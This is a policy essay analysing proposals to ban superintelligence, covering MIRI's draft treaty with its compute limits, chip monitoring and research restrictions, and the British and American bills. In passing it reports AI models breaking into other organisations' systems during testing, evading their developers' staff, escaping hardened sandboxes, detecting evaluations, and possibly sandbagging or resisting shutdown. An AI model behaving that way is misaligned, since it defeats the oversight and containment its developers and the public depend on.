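The signatories disagree on whether they asked for a ban. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and would simply require adequate safety measures. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor in Sydney who also signed, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" in an article republished by Asia Times. Williams's description is closer to the text, which uses the word "prohibition". Russell's description would be fair if adequate safety measures existed, but he and most of the other scientists who signed believe nobody has them yet.

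Tegmark says the vagueness was deliberate. He points out that campaigners against child pornography first established that people wanted a ban, and experts later worked out the details, such as whether a child was someone under 16 or under 18. He makes the same argument about child labour. The preamble says the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of the opposition to a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge requires people both to share an opinion and to know that others share it. A senator who privately worries about superintelligence may say nothing for years if she thinks she is alone, but a list that includes both Bannon and Rice could show her that she isn't.

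Superintelligence has no agreed central example, which weakens the comparison with child labour. When people campaigned against child labour, everybody could picture a nine-year-old in a coal mine, and the arguments over definitions were about teenagers near the boundary. Ball asks how a system that had solved mathematics and outperformed every lawyer could fail to be superintelligent, while Tegmark means a system that could run its own factories and no longer need people. Two politicians could therefore both promise to ban superintelligence and have very different machines in mind.

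Ball's sharper complaint is that the Statement was easy to sign because it left out the unpleasant parts, and that any specific version "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. The writer Scott Alexander defended announcing a goal before agreeing on a method, and asked why even Ball's version of a ban would be worse than doing nothing. Announcing the goal first seems reasonable, because people can oppose something before they know how to prevent it. But the total of 134,015 signatures overstates support for any particular law, because some signatories would probably balk at its inspections and penalties.

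A commenter defending the Statement argues that it might not need a law, and cites the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA research, when biologists voluntarily suspended experiments that joined genes from different species. The moratorium worked, and ended after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. But the biologists had named particular types of experiment, and they were largely pausing their own work. The heads of the companies doing most of the work on advanced AI declined to sign the Statement. Several of them had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask them to stop any work.

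The Statement has at least reached some legislators. In February 2026 Lord Hunt, a former British minister, cited it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* and urged Britain to lead negotiations for an international moratorium. This is some evidence that Tegmark's plan to build political will first and leave the drafting until later can work, although Hunt also mentions ControlAI, a campaign group that was already pressing for a ban.

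The precedent Hunt cites shows how slow that plan can be. He praises Britain for setting standards for in vitro fertilisation before the technology had "fully materialised", but the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978 and Parliament didn't pass its law until 1990, after years of argument over embryo research. The law is clear, because it forbids researchers to keep an embryo for more than 14 days and an inspector only has to check the date. But it took 12 years, and Tegmark fears that superintelligence could arrive before governments have even set their first safety standards.

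## MIRI's draft treaty: limits on compute and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has tried to base a ban on superintelligence on a limit that inspectors can measure, like the 14-day limit in Britain's embryo law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles with a long commentary. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing used to train AI models, tracks the chips and bans some kinds of research.

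The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, but the treaty doesn't require such a test. Unauthorised training above the treaty's limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an inspector only has to prove that a developer exceeded a limit without authorisation, and can do so before the system is finished.

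| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Holding chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

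The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer uses half of that capacity, 16 chips perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second and take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues give half these times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast. Either way, somebody with an unmonitored cluster could pass the lower limit within weeks but would need years for a forbidden run.

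The lower limit, 10^22 FLOP, covers modest projects. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $11,000, and one of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.1 million. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches the lower limit after 240 billion tokens of training text. If a group of Danish hospitals wanted to train such a model on patient records, it would have to submit its code and let the treaty's staff examine all the data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the data centre, and either side could refuse permission. The draft allows exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests. These would probably have to be granted often, or the inspectors would spend most of their time on harmless projects.

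The limits apply to each training run, and the draft does not specify whether compute from several runs on the same model is added together. A developer could request 12 rounds of further training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each and exceed 10^24 FLOP in total. Inspectors would see every request and could refuse, but negotiators would do better to settle the question in the treaty text.

### Finding the chips

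Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total speed, would have to keep them in a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would list every cluster, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

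An appendix to the draft gives a schedule for finding the clusters.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, with 8-bit numbers | When inspectors should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The schedule in the appendix would give governments about as long to find most clusters as the owner would need for a forbidden run. The largest data centres could finish one on the first morning, but they are also the hardest to hide. The schedule conflicts with the treaty's own Article V, which gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, because it allows the search for clusters of 30 chips to continue into the second year.

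Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones because they use far less electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and analysts can spot the power lines needed to supply that much in satellite images. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. To find the smaller ones, governments would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers.

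The records already miss many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000, gathered in one place, would be enough to complete a forbidden training run in an afternoon, though a building that size would be visible. Spreading them over a hundred sites would make them much harder to find but also much less useful, because chips training one model have to exchange data constantly. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. But inspectors would have to notice the connection, and MIRI was still publishing work on how to detect distributed training in April 2026.

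New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Inspectors would watch the factories and follow each chip to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. MIRI's earlier catalogue of methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), cautions that the shared export controls that would support this appear difficult to maintain if a member country later decides to break the agreement.

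### Checking what the chips are doing

The treaty would let people keep running existing models, so inspectors would also need to tell training from ordinary use. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore install slow connections between the chips, which would still let customers use a chatbot but make it impractical to train a new one. They could also measure power use, put up tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

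A government can already station inspectors in a data centre, and anyone can confirm that a machine is off. Remote monitoring is much less mature, so the treaty would need inspectors on site until it is ready. Scher and colleagues rely on an outside estimate that secure mechanisms built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate appeared. They hope that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years.

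Research in 2026 has concentrated on equipment that engineers could add to existing data centres. In June, Cankaya, who works at MIRI, proposed such a system for rival states in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out its errors. An Oxford design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specifies a gateway that would block hidden channels out of a cluster without requiring either government to trust the other's processors. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. This low cost suggests that lack of interest has held the work back as much as technical difficulty has. But a demonstration would not show that the device could withstand several years of attacks by a rival's intelligence service.

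A treaty that limited only the amount of training would at least require less verification than many other proposals. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists claims governments might want to check, including those about safety testing, the results of capability evaluations and the uses of a finished model. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's main limit could ignore most of these, and a model could not defeat them by sandbagging, because they would count training operations rather than judge the model's answers.

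### Too strict and too loose

Even a perfectly enforced limit on compute would sometimes forbid models that nobody calls superintelligent. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the treaty's limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, but it adds duties rather than forbidding the model.

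Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict it before training, or knows how much training would produce a superintelligence. They chose a low limit to leave a margin for error, and don't claim that models just above it are dangerous. Owners could keep running their existing models, which would reduce the loss, but the world would still give up most of the benefits of better general-purpose models.

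A fixed compute limit can also permit models that are too capable, and this problem gets worse as training methods improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then three years from now a training run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. If it improves sixfold a year, the same run will achieve what now takes 216 times as much, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is in the range of the largest training runs of 2025.

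| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 run would match after three years, in today's FLOP | Time until one H100 does the work of 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 4 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 | 8 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study, and Scher and colleagues use a threefold rate from the same research. The 60-fold rate comes from an analysis MIRI published in December 2025 of "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly developers can match an ability someone else has already reached. Matching an ability is easier than reaching a new one because developers can copy published methods and train on the leader's answers. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how soon a legal training run might produce a superintelligence,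 but a better one to how soon a small laboratory might match today's best models.

Measurements of the rate are also fragile. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models that reached the same estimated ability with different amounts of compute, the results can mislead when the models' release dates are close together. If a model used a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, a careless calculation would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year.

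Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) takes an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year, and finds that the gain depends heavily on the size of the training run. For tiny models trained with 10^16 FLOP, it could be only 20-fold, or about 35% a year. At the scale of 2023's models, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Progress in jumps is worse for a treaty than steady progress, because governments might conclude after several years of little progress that their limit was safe, just before someone found another improvement as large as the transformer.

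A treaty could lower its limits as efficiency improves, but not for long. If efficiency tripled every year, the cap of 16 chips would have to fall below a single H100 in two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. They therefore want to slow the gains in efficiency by restricting the research that produces them.

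The compute limit also doesn't cover improvements made after training. Developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer or by giving it better tools, and neither counts as training under the draft. Scher and colleagues admit that these gains could weaken the agreement if governments wait too long to adopt it.

### Restricting research

Article VIII would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture chips. An office of the Coalition Technical Body would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general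 abilities.

That boundary would be difficult to apply. Suppose a hospital researcher finds a way to train an X-ray model with a tenth of the usual compute. Her project is legal, but the method might work equally well for a chatbot. If so, it would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for general-purpose AI and fall under the restrictions. She may not know whether it works for chatbots until she tries it, and the trial itself could break the rules. Under the draft, she would report the discovery through a secure channel, which is sensible, but she might have to give up a publication important to her career.

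Monitoring compute does little to detect such work. An experiment with 10^20 FLOP takes a single H100 a little over two days, and from outside it looks like any other use of a computer. The finding that efficiency gains depend on scale is somewhat reassuring. If the most valuable ideas show their full benefit only in large training runs, someone with a few hidden chips will have trouble telling which ideas are valuable. But one researcher's discovery could spread quickly if it is published, as the transformer's design was.

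Inspectors would mostly have to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that seemed especially risky. This could work for famous researchers at large companies, but it seems much less likely to find three unknown researchers with a new idea, because about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basic techniques.

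The draft includes one indirect check on research. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so if an inspector finds an unfamiliar method in the code, somebody has probably done forbidden research. But this check catches only developers who declare their training runs.

MIRI's follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), describes itself as early work and lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, including search warrants, reviews of training code and spying. It says that some aren't ready and that others may turn out to be undesirable. The compute limits depend on research restrictions that nobody yet knows how to verify well.

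The restrictions might also fail in court. The United States already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing mathematics about training AI would probably raise the same question again.

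### Who decides, and what happens to a violator

An Executive Council would run the coalition. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty from pressure to relax it. That is true of a vote to raise the limit. But better training methods make a fixed limit less strict without any vote, and either government could then block the tightening needed to keep the rule as strict as it was.

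The veto is a bigger problem for inspections. Suppose American satellites photograph a suspected hidden data centre on a Chinese military base. The United States could request a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so China could block it. Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. Copying that rule would mean little in a council of two, so the negotiators would need a different one, such as an automatic right to a few inspections a year.

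The same veto applies to punishment. When the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. It could do this to Brazil or France, for example, but it could hardly do it to China or the United States, because each would have to vote against itself.

That leaves action by individual states. Under Article XII, any party with "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging software to seizing chips and bombing a data centre. Except in emergencies, it must try sanctions and diplomacy first. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and why, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat is over. The other parties promise not to treat the attack as aggression. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, although the United States or China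 could veto the verdict on its own attack.

Scher and colleagues reply that states already do such things, and cite the Stuxnet computer virus and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, both aimed at Iran's nuclear programme. They think stating the rules openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. This is reasonable, but both examples were attacks on a country without nuclear weapons. An American president who was sure that China was cheating would still have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed state.

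Article XII also makes the errors in the compute limit much more serious. A country outside the treaty might use 1,000 H100s for 46 days to train a model in its own language, with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is half the compute of DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download. Under the draft's presumption, the coalition could still treat the project as an attempt to build superintelligence. A careful government would conclude that an air strike was neither necessary nor proportionate, but a hostile one could use the presumption as an excuse. The UN Charter protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a language model is close to an armed attack.

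A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still face Protective Actions after leaving. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States dismantling its data centres in order to leave. The draft's commentary suggests stronger measures, such as switches that would let each of the two governments permanently disable the other's chips.

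### Costs and secrets

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up valuable uses of AI, end the American lead and hurt the industry and financial markets. They also expect the halt to last until the safety problem is solved, which could take decades. In the version they presented to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in 2026, they answer that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far above the risk that governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry.

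If the risk really is 10%, this is a strong argument for accepting great sacrifices. But it includes only the danger of having no treaty. A treaty would leave some chance of a secret project and add some chance of a war over one, so the 10% should be compared with the danger under a treaty. People who put the original risk at 0.01%, as Dean Ball did, would reject the treaty however well the inspections worked.

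Some people would prefer a short pause in which AI systems did much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough at that research, and that nobody could be confident of their honesty. The first objection might be wrong, but the second is hard to dismiss because some models can already detect when they are being tested.

Under the draft, the American and Chinese governments would decide when to end the ban, perhaps after safety researchers had built a record of success over several years. Everyone else would have the right to make suggestions. The 2025 Statement did not name anyone who could end its ban.

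Inspectors who can check a training run may also learn how to copy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could achieve this. MIRI's draft treaty relies on supervised access, access logs and a rule against removing data from the building. But the Coalition Technical Body would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so a French company would have reason to worry about both governments.

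Military and intelligence data centres would get lighter inspections, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. Neither government would be likely to sign without this concession, but a government that wanted to cheat would have reason to put its project in one of these data centres.

### Surveillance and political will

The treaty would give governments lists of chips and researchers, the power to switch off data centres, and a reason to question scientists about their work, all of which would be useful to a dictator. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, and that narrow legal powers and international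 oversight could limit abuse.

The reply is fair if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for decades and get very little in return. The safeguards would also be weakest where people most need them. The draft forbids governments from punishing whistleblowers and requires the parties to offer them asylum, but a Chinese engineer who knew of a secret military project would have to get out of the country before those protections helped much.

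The most common objection to the treaty is that no government would sign it. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says this is "often true of many policies right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change it. It also describes smaller steps, in which the United States and China would first renounce certain uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other before large training runs, and only later negotiate limits that both could verify.

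In autumn 2026 the two governments completed part of the second step by agreeing on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The aims Treasury Secretary Bessent listed before the Shenzhen meeting did not include tracking chips or giving notice of training runs. Those measures would be more useful for a later treaty, because they would give each government a record of the other's chips before either had a reason to hide them.

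Delay makes the treaty harder to enforce, since chips spread and training gets cheaper. It also changes which models people could keep running. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later OpenAI concluded that Astra could carry out the most serious kind of cyberattack in its framework. A treaty signed after that would also have to control what finished models do, and Scher and colleagues concede that this would require more invasive inspections than their draft does.

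## The British and American bills to ban superintelligence

MIRI's treaty requires the United States and China to agree, but a single legislature can ban superintelligence in its own country. In September 2026, members of the British and American legislatures introduced bills to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

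In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The British bill defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to the state, while the American bill also compares the system with humans.

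### A capability to neutralise the authorities

The British bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom (quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). The damage must result from a "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" as they do their work.

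This definition does not depend on intelligence, so a court would not have to compare the system with people or settle arguments about the 2025 Statement's phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks". But a narrow program would qualify if it were dangerous enough. An AI worm that could shut down the computers of the police and the armed forces for a week might count as a superintelligence, even if it could do little else.

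Some very dangerous systems would fall outside the definition. A model that gave a terrorist a working recipe for a virus could do enormous damage to British security, but the damage would come from the virus, not from the model's ability to disable any authority. The drafters may have intended this, since their main concern is losing control of AI.

The "relevant human authorities" must be exercising "their functions", which suggests ministers, police and soldiers more than company managers. On that reading, OpenAI's agents did not show the forbidden capability merely by evading OpenAI's staff. But a military system might have it. An AI system that the Ministry of Defence bought to jam an enemy's headquarters could presumably jam a British one too. An exemption for defence would solve this problem, but it would exempt some of the systems that could do the most harm if people lost control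 of them.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, before its full text was public, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill twenty days after the announcement, their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead defined it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

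Suppose a developer compares its model with people in 100 domains. The model beats typical adults in 70 domains and equals them in 10. It beats leading experts in 20 and equals them in 15.

| Compared with | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | "Exceeds" across "most domains" |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adults | 80 of 100, banned | 70 of 100, banned |
| Leading experts | 35 of 100, arguable | 20 of 100, allowed |

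The new wording clearly allows this model only if the law compares it with experts. If "human" performance means that of a typical adult, both versions ban it. The choice of comparison group therefore matters more than the change from "match" to "exceed", and neither the summary nor the release specifies that group.

The first summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level, but the release omits this. That wording would let an inspector add better tools to a model before testing it. Without it, a developer could argue that only the system as sold counts, even if a customer could quickly make it much more capable.

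Both versions contain an alternative test based on power. In the summary, a system qualified if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The release mentions only overthrowing it. The narrower wording is a big improvement, because a network of chatbots spreading false stories about an election could be said to undermine a government. The American test is now much harder to meet than the British one. A system that could disable Britain's military communications for a week might well cause "serious damage" to national security, but it would fall far short of disempowering humanity.

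### Four systems

The American bill also bans "precursor" systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system.

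| System | American test of human performance, as in the later release | American precursor rule | British definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Depends on which humans | Very probably | Arguable |
| 1,000 cooperating agents | Depends on whether they are one system | Yes, if any has a listed trait | Possibly |
| Automated AI researcher, poor at everything else | No | Yes | Probably not |

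The chess engine is easy. It plays better than any human, but in only one domain, and it can't threaten a government.

GPT-6 Astra can probably beat a typical adult in most written tests, but it is much less clear whether it beats leading specialists in most fields. This hardly matters under the precursor rule, because the rule's list includes the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and Astra broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in OpenAI's tests. In Britain, a prosecutor could argue that a model able to do this could also attack the networks that the police or the army depend on. The defence would reply that the version on sale refuses such requests. A judge would have to decide whether "capability" means what the model does with its safeguards on or what somebody could make it do without them.

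The thousand agents are hard to classify because both bills refer to a "system". In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark said that a "massive cluster of AIs" collectively smarter than all of humanity would "certainly count". A thousand agents of ordinary ability fall far short of that, though the Hugging Face intrusion suggested that cooperating agents may manage things that one copy could not. If a single company runs all the agents, a court could reasonably treat them as one system. But if they belong to a thousand customers and start cooperating through a public message board, nobody has developed or deployed the group, and it is hard to see whom to charge.

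The two bills differ most on the automated AI researcher. The American bill would make it illegal from the day it could "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, which is the first trait on the bill's list. It would be illegal even though it is too narrow for the American test of human performance and doing research does not by itself disable any authority. Under the British bill, the government could treat the system as a precursor and restrict it, but might decide not to.

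### Watching precursors or banning them

The British bill defines precursors as resources or inputs that somebody could use to develop superintelligence. The government could monitor and restrict them to prevent them from contributing materially to its development. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows factories to use phosgene as long as they report it.

The government would have a lot of discretion, because nearly everything used in AI could contribute to superintelligence. For example, a British data centre might rent 5,000 chips to banks for detecting fraud, but a developer could rent the same chips to train a model. Officials might require the owner to report large customers, or to ask permission before renting more than 1,000 chips to one customer. Either rule would be clear enough to obey, but Parliament would be leaving the most important decisions to ministers. A later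 government could use the same powers to restrict very little, or to restrict companies it disliked.

LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published nine months before the bill, proposed the AI Security Institute as the regulator. The institute already tests leading models, so it has the expertise. But a company may be less willing to show the institute an unreleased model if the institute could later help to ban it, so the law would need to give the institute a right of access.

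The American bill lists six traits as precursors to superintelligence and makes them offences. The rule is more predictable if only those six traits count. If they are just examples, the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence covers a great deal. A chess program that improves by playing against itself uses a general learning method, and a prosecutor could argue that this method might eventually lead to superintelligence.

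Even the first listed trait is hard to apply. Suppose AI researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and an assistant makes the coding ten times as fast. Their work then takes 64% as long as before, so it is about 1.6 times as fast overall. The assistant has come close to automating one task, but it has not automated "the process", and people could disagree about whether 1.6 times is "greatly" faster.

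In Reason, Del Schlangen applies the same words to Anthropic's models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that these models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling is a "great" acceleration, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The bill's sponsors said in their release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories are developing now.

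This objection is strong if the sponsors meant to stop only future machines, as the bill's title suggests, but weaker if they also meant to ban some current systems. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons, and "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Even so, a voter who read only the title would not expect the bill to ban a tool that speeds up programming.

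The words "possess" and "fund" extend the rule well beyond the laboratories. A university that had downloaded a model with a listed trait would break the law by keeping the file. A pension fund that bought newly issued shares in the developer might be funding it, but one that bought existing shares from another investor would give the developer no money. Lawmakers could fix these cases with exceptions, but they would have to write many.

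### The pause and the new department

The American bill also includes a temporary pause that applies regardless of what a system can do. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes it as covering models trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The bill counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the pause by switching to integer arithmetic.

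During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or deploy one they hadn't yet released. Read literally, this would forbid some safety repairs. If criminals found a way to make a released model help with cyberattacks, its developer could not retrain it to refuse. The company could withdraw the model or add a separate filter, but the bill would be better if it allowed safety repairs.

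The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Full staffing is an odd condition, because large government departments nearly always have vacancies. The president would also have some control over the timing, and could prolong the pause by leaving senior posts empty or shorten it by rushing through weak rules.

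The department's secretary would adjust the 10^25 threshold every year, which would help it keep up with better training methods. But the secretary could also raise the threshold until it covered hardly any models. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, so only a new law could lift it. That avoids the Statement's problem of deciding when there is enough scientific agreement or public support, but it leaves no legal way to use a superintelligence that scientists had found to be safe.

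### Destruction and punishment

The new department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Removing a capability is difficult because a developer may suppress it without erasing it, and extra training can bring it back. Destroying a model is simple if the only copy is on a known computer, but otherwise officials would have to find the backups and any copies that employees or thieves had taken. A system that could overthrow the government might also prevent officials from deleting it. The power is most likely to work against systems that are illegal but easy to contain.

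The model would be the main evidence at a trial, and the developer's lawyers would want their own experts to test it before anyone destroyed it. Somebody would have to store it securely for months or years, but the law forbids anyone to possess it, so the department would need an exemption for itself and the court.

Individuals who broke the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Some people could also be barred from the AI industry for ten years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that permanently dissolves the company.

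The threat of dissolution should frighten a small company that only builds AI models. It may be less credible against Google, because prosecutors might be reluctant to ask for a penalty that would take away email, maps and online storage from people who had nothing to do with the offence. A large fine, or an order to close only the AI division, would be milder but could deter companies better if they expected the government to use it.

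### What would a court need to see?

Prosecutors could enforce the pause mostly with records of chips, electricity and training runs. The defence might dispute the total computing power used, but two engineers with the same records would usually calculate similar totals.

Proving that a system exceeds humans across most domains would take much more work. As with the Statement, the result would depend on which domains were counted. If the law didn't list the domains, each side could present its own list, and the jury would have to choose between two sets of expert witnesses.

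For the automated researcher, the best evidence would probably be inside the company. Prosecutors could compare how long similar projects took before and after staff started using the system, and read what managers wrote about it. But faster work might also come from extra staff or more chips. A trial that randomly assigned researchers to work with or without the system would help, but a company facing prosecution would be unlikely to run one voluntarily.

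The British definition creates the opposite difficulty, because fully demonstrating that a system meets it would involve disabling the authorities. A court would have to rely on simulations or smaller attacks. If a system took over a copy of a police network in 6 of 10 attempts, that would be strong evidence that it could take over the network as it was during the test. It wouldn't prove that the system could seriously damage national security, because the police might disconnect the computers and carry on by radio.

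### Could a developer know it was breaking the law?

Americans have a constitutional right to fair notice of what a criminal law forbids. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand, or that leaves prosecutors free to decide what it means. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The wording was too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then decide how much risk was too much.

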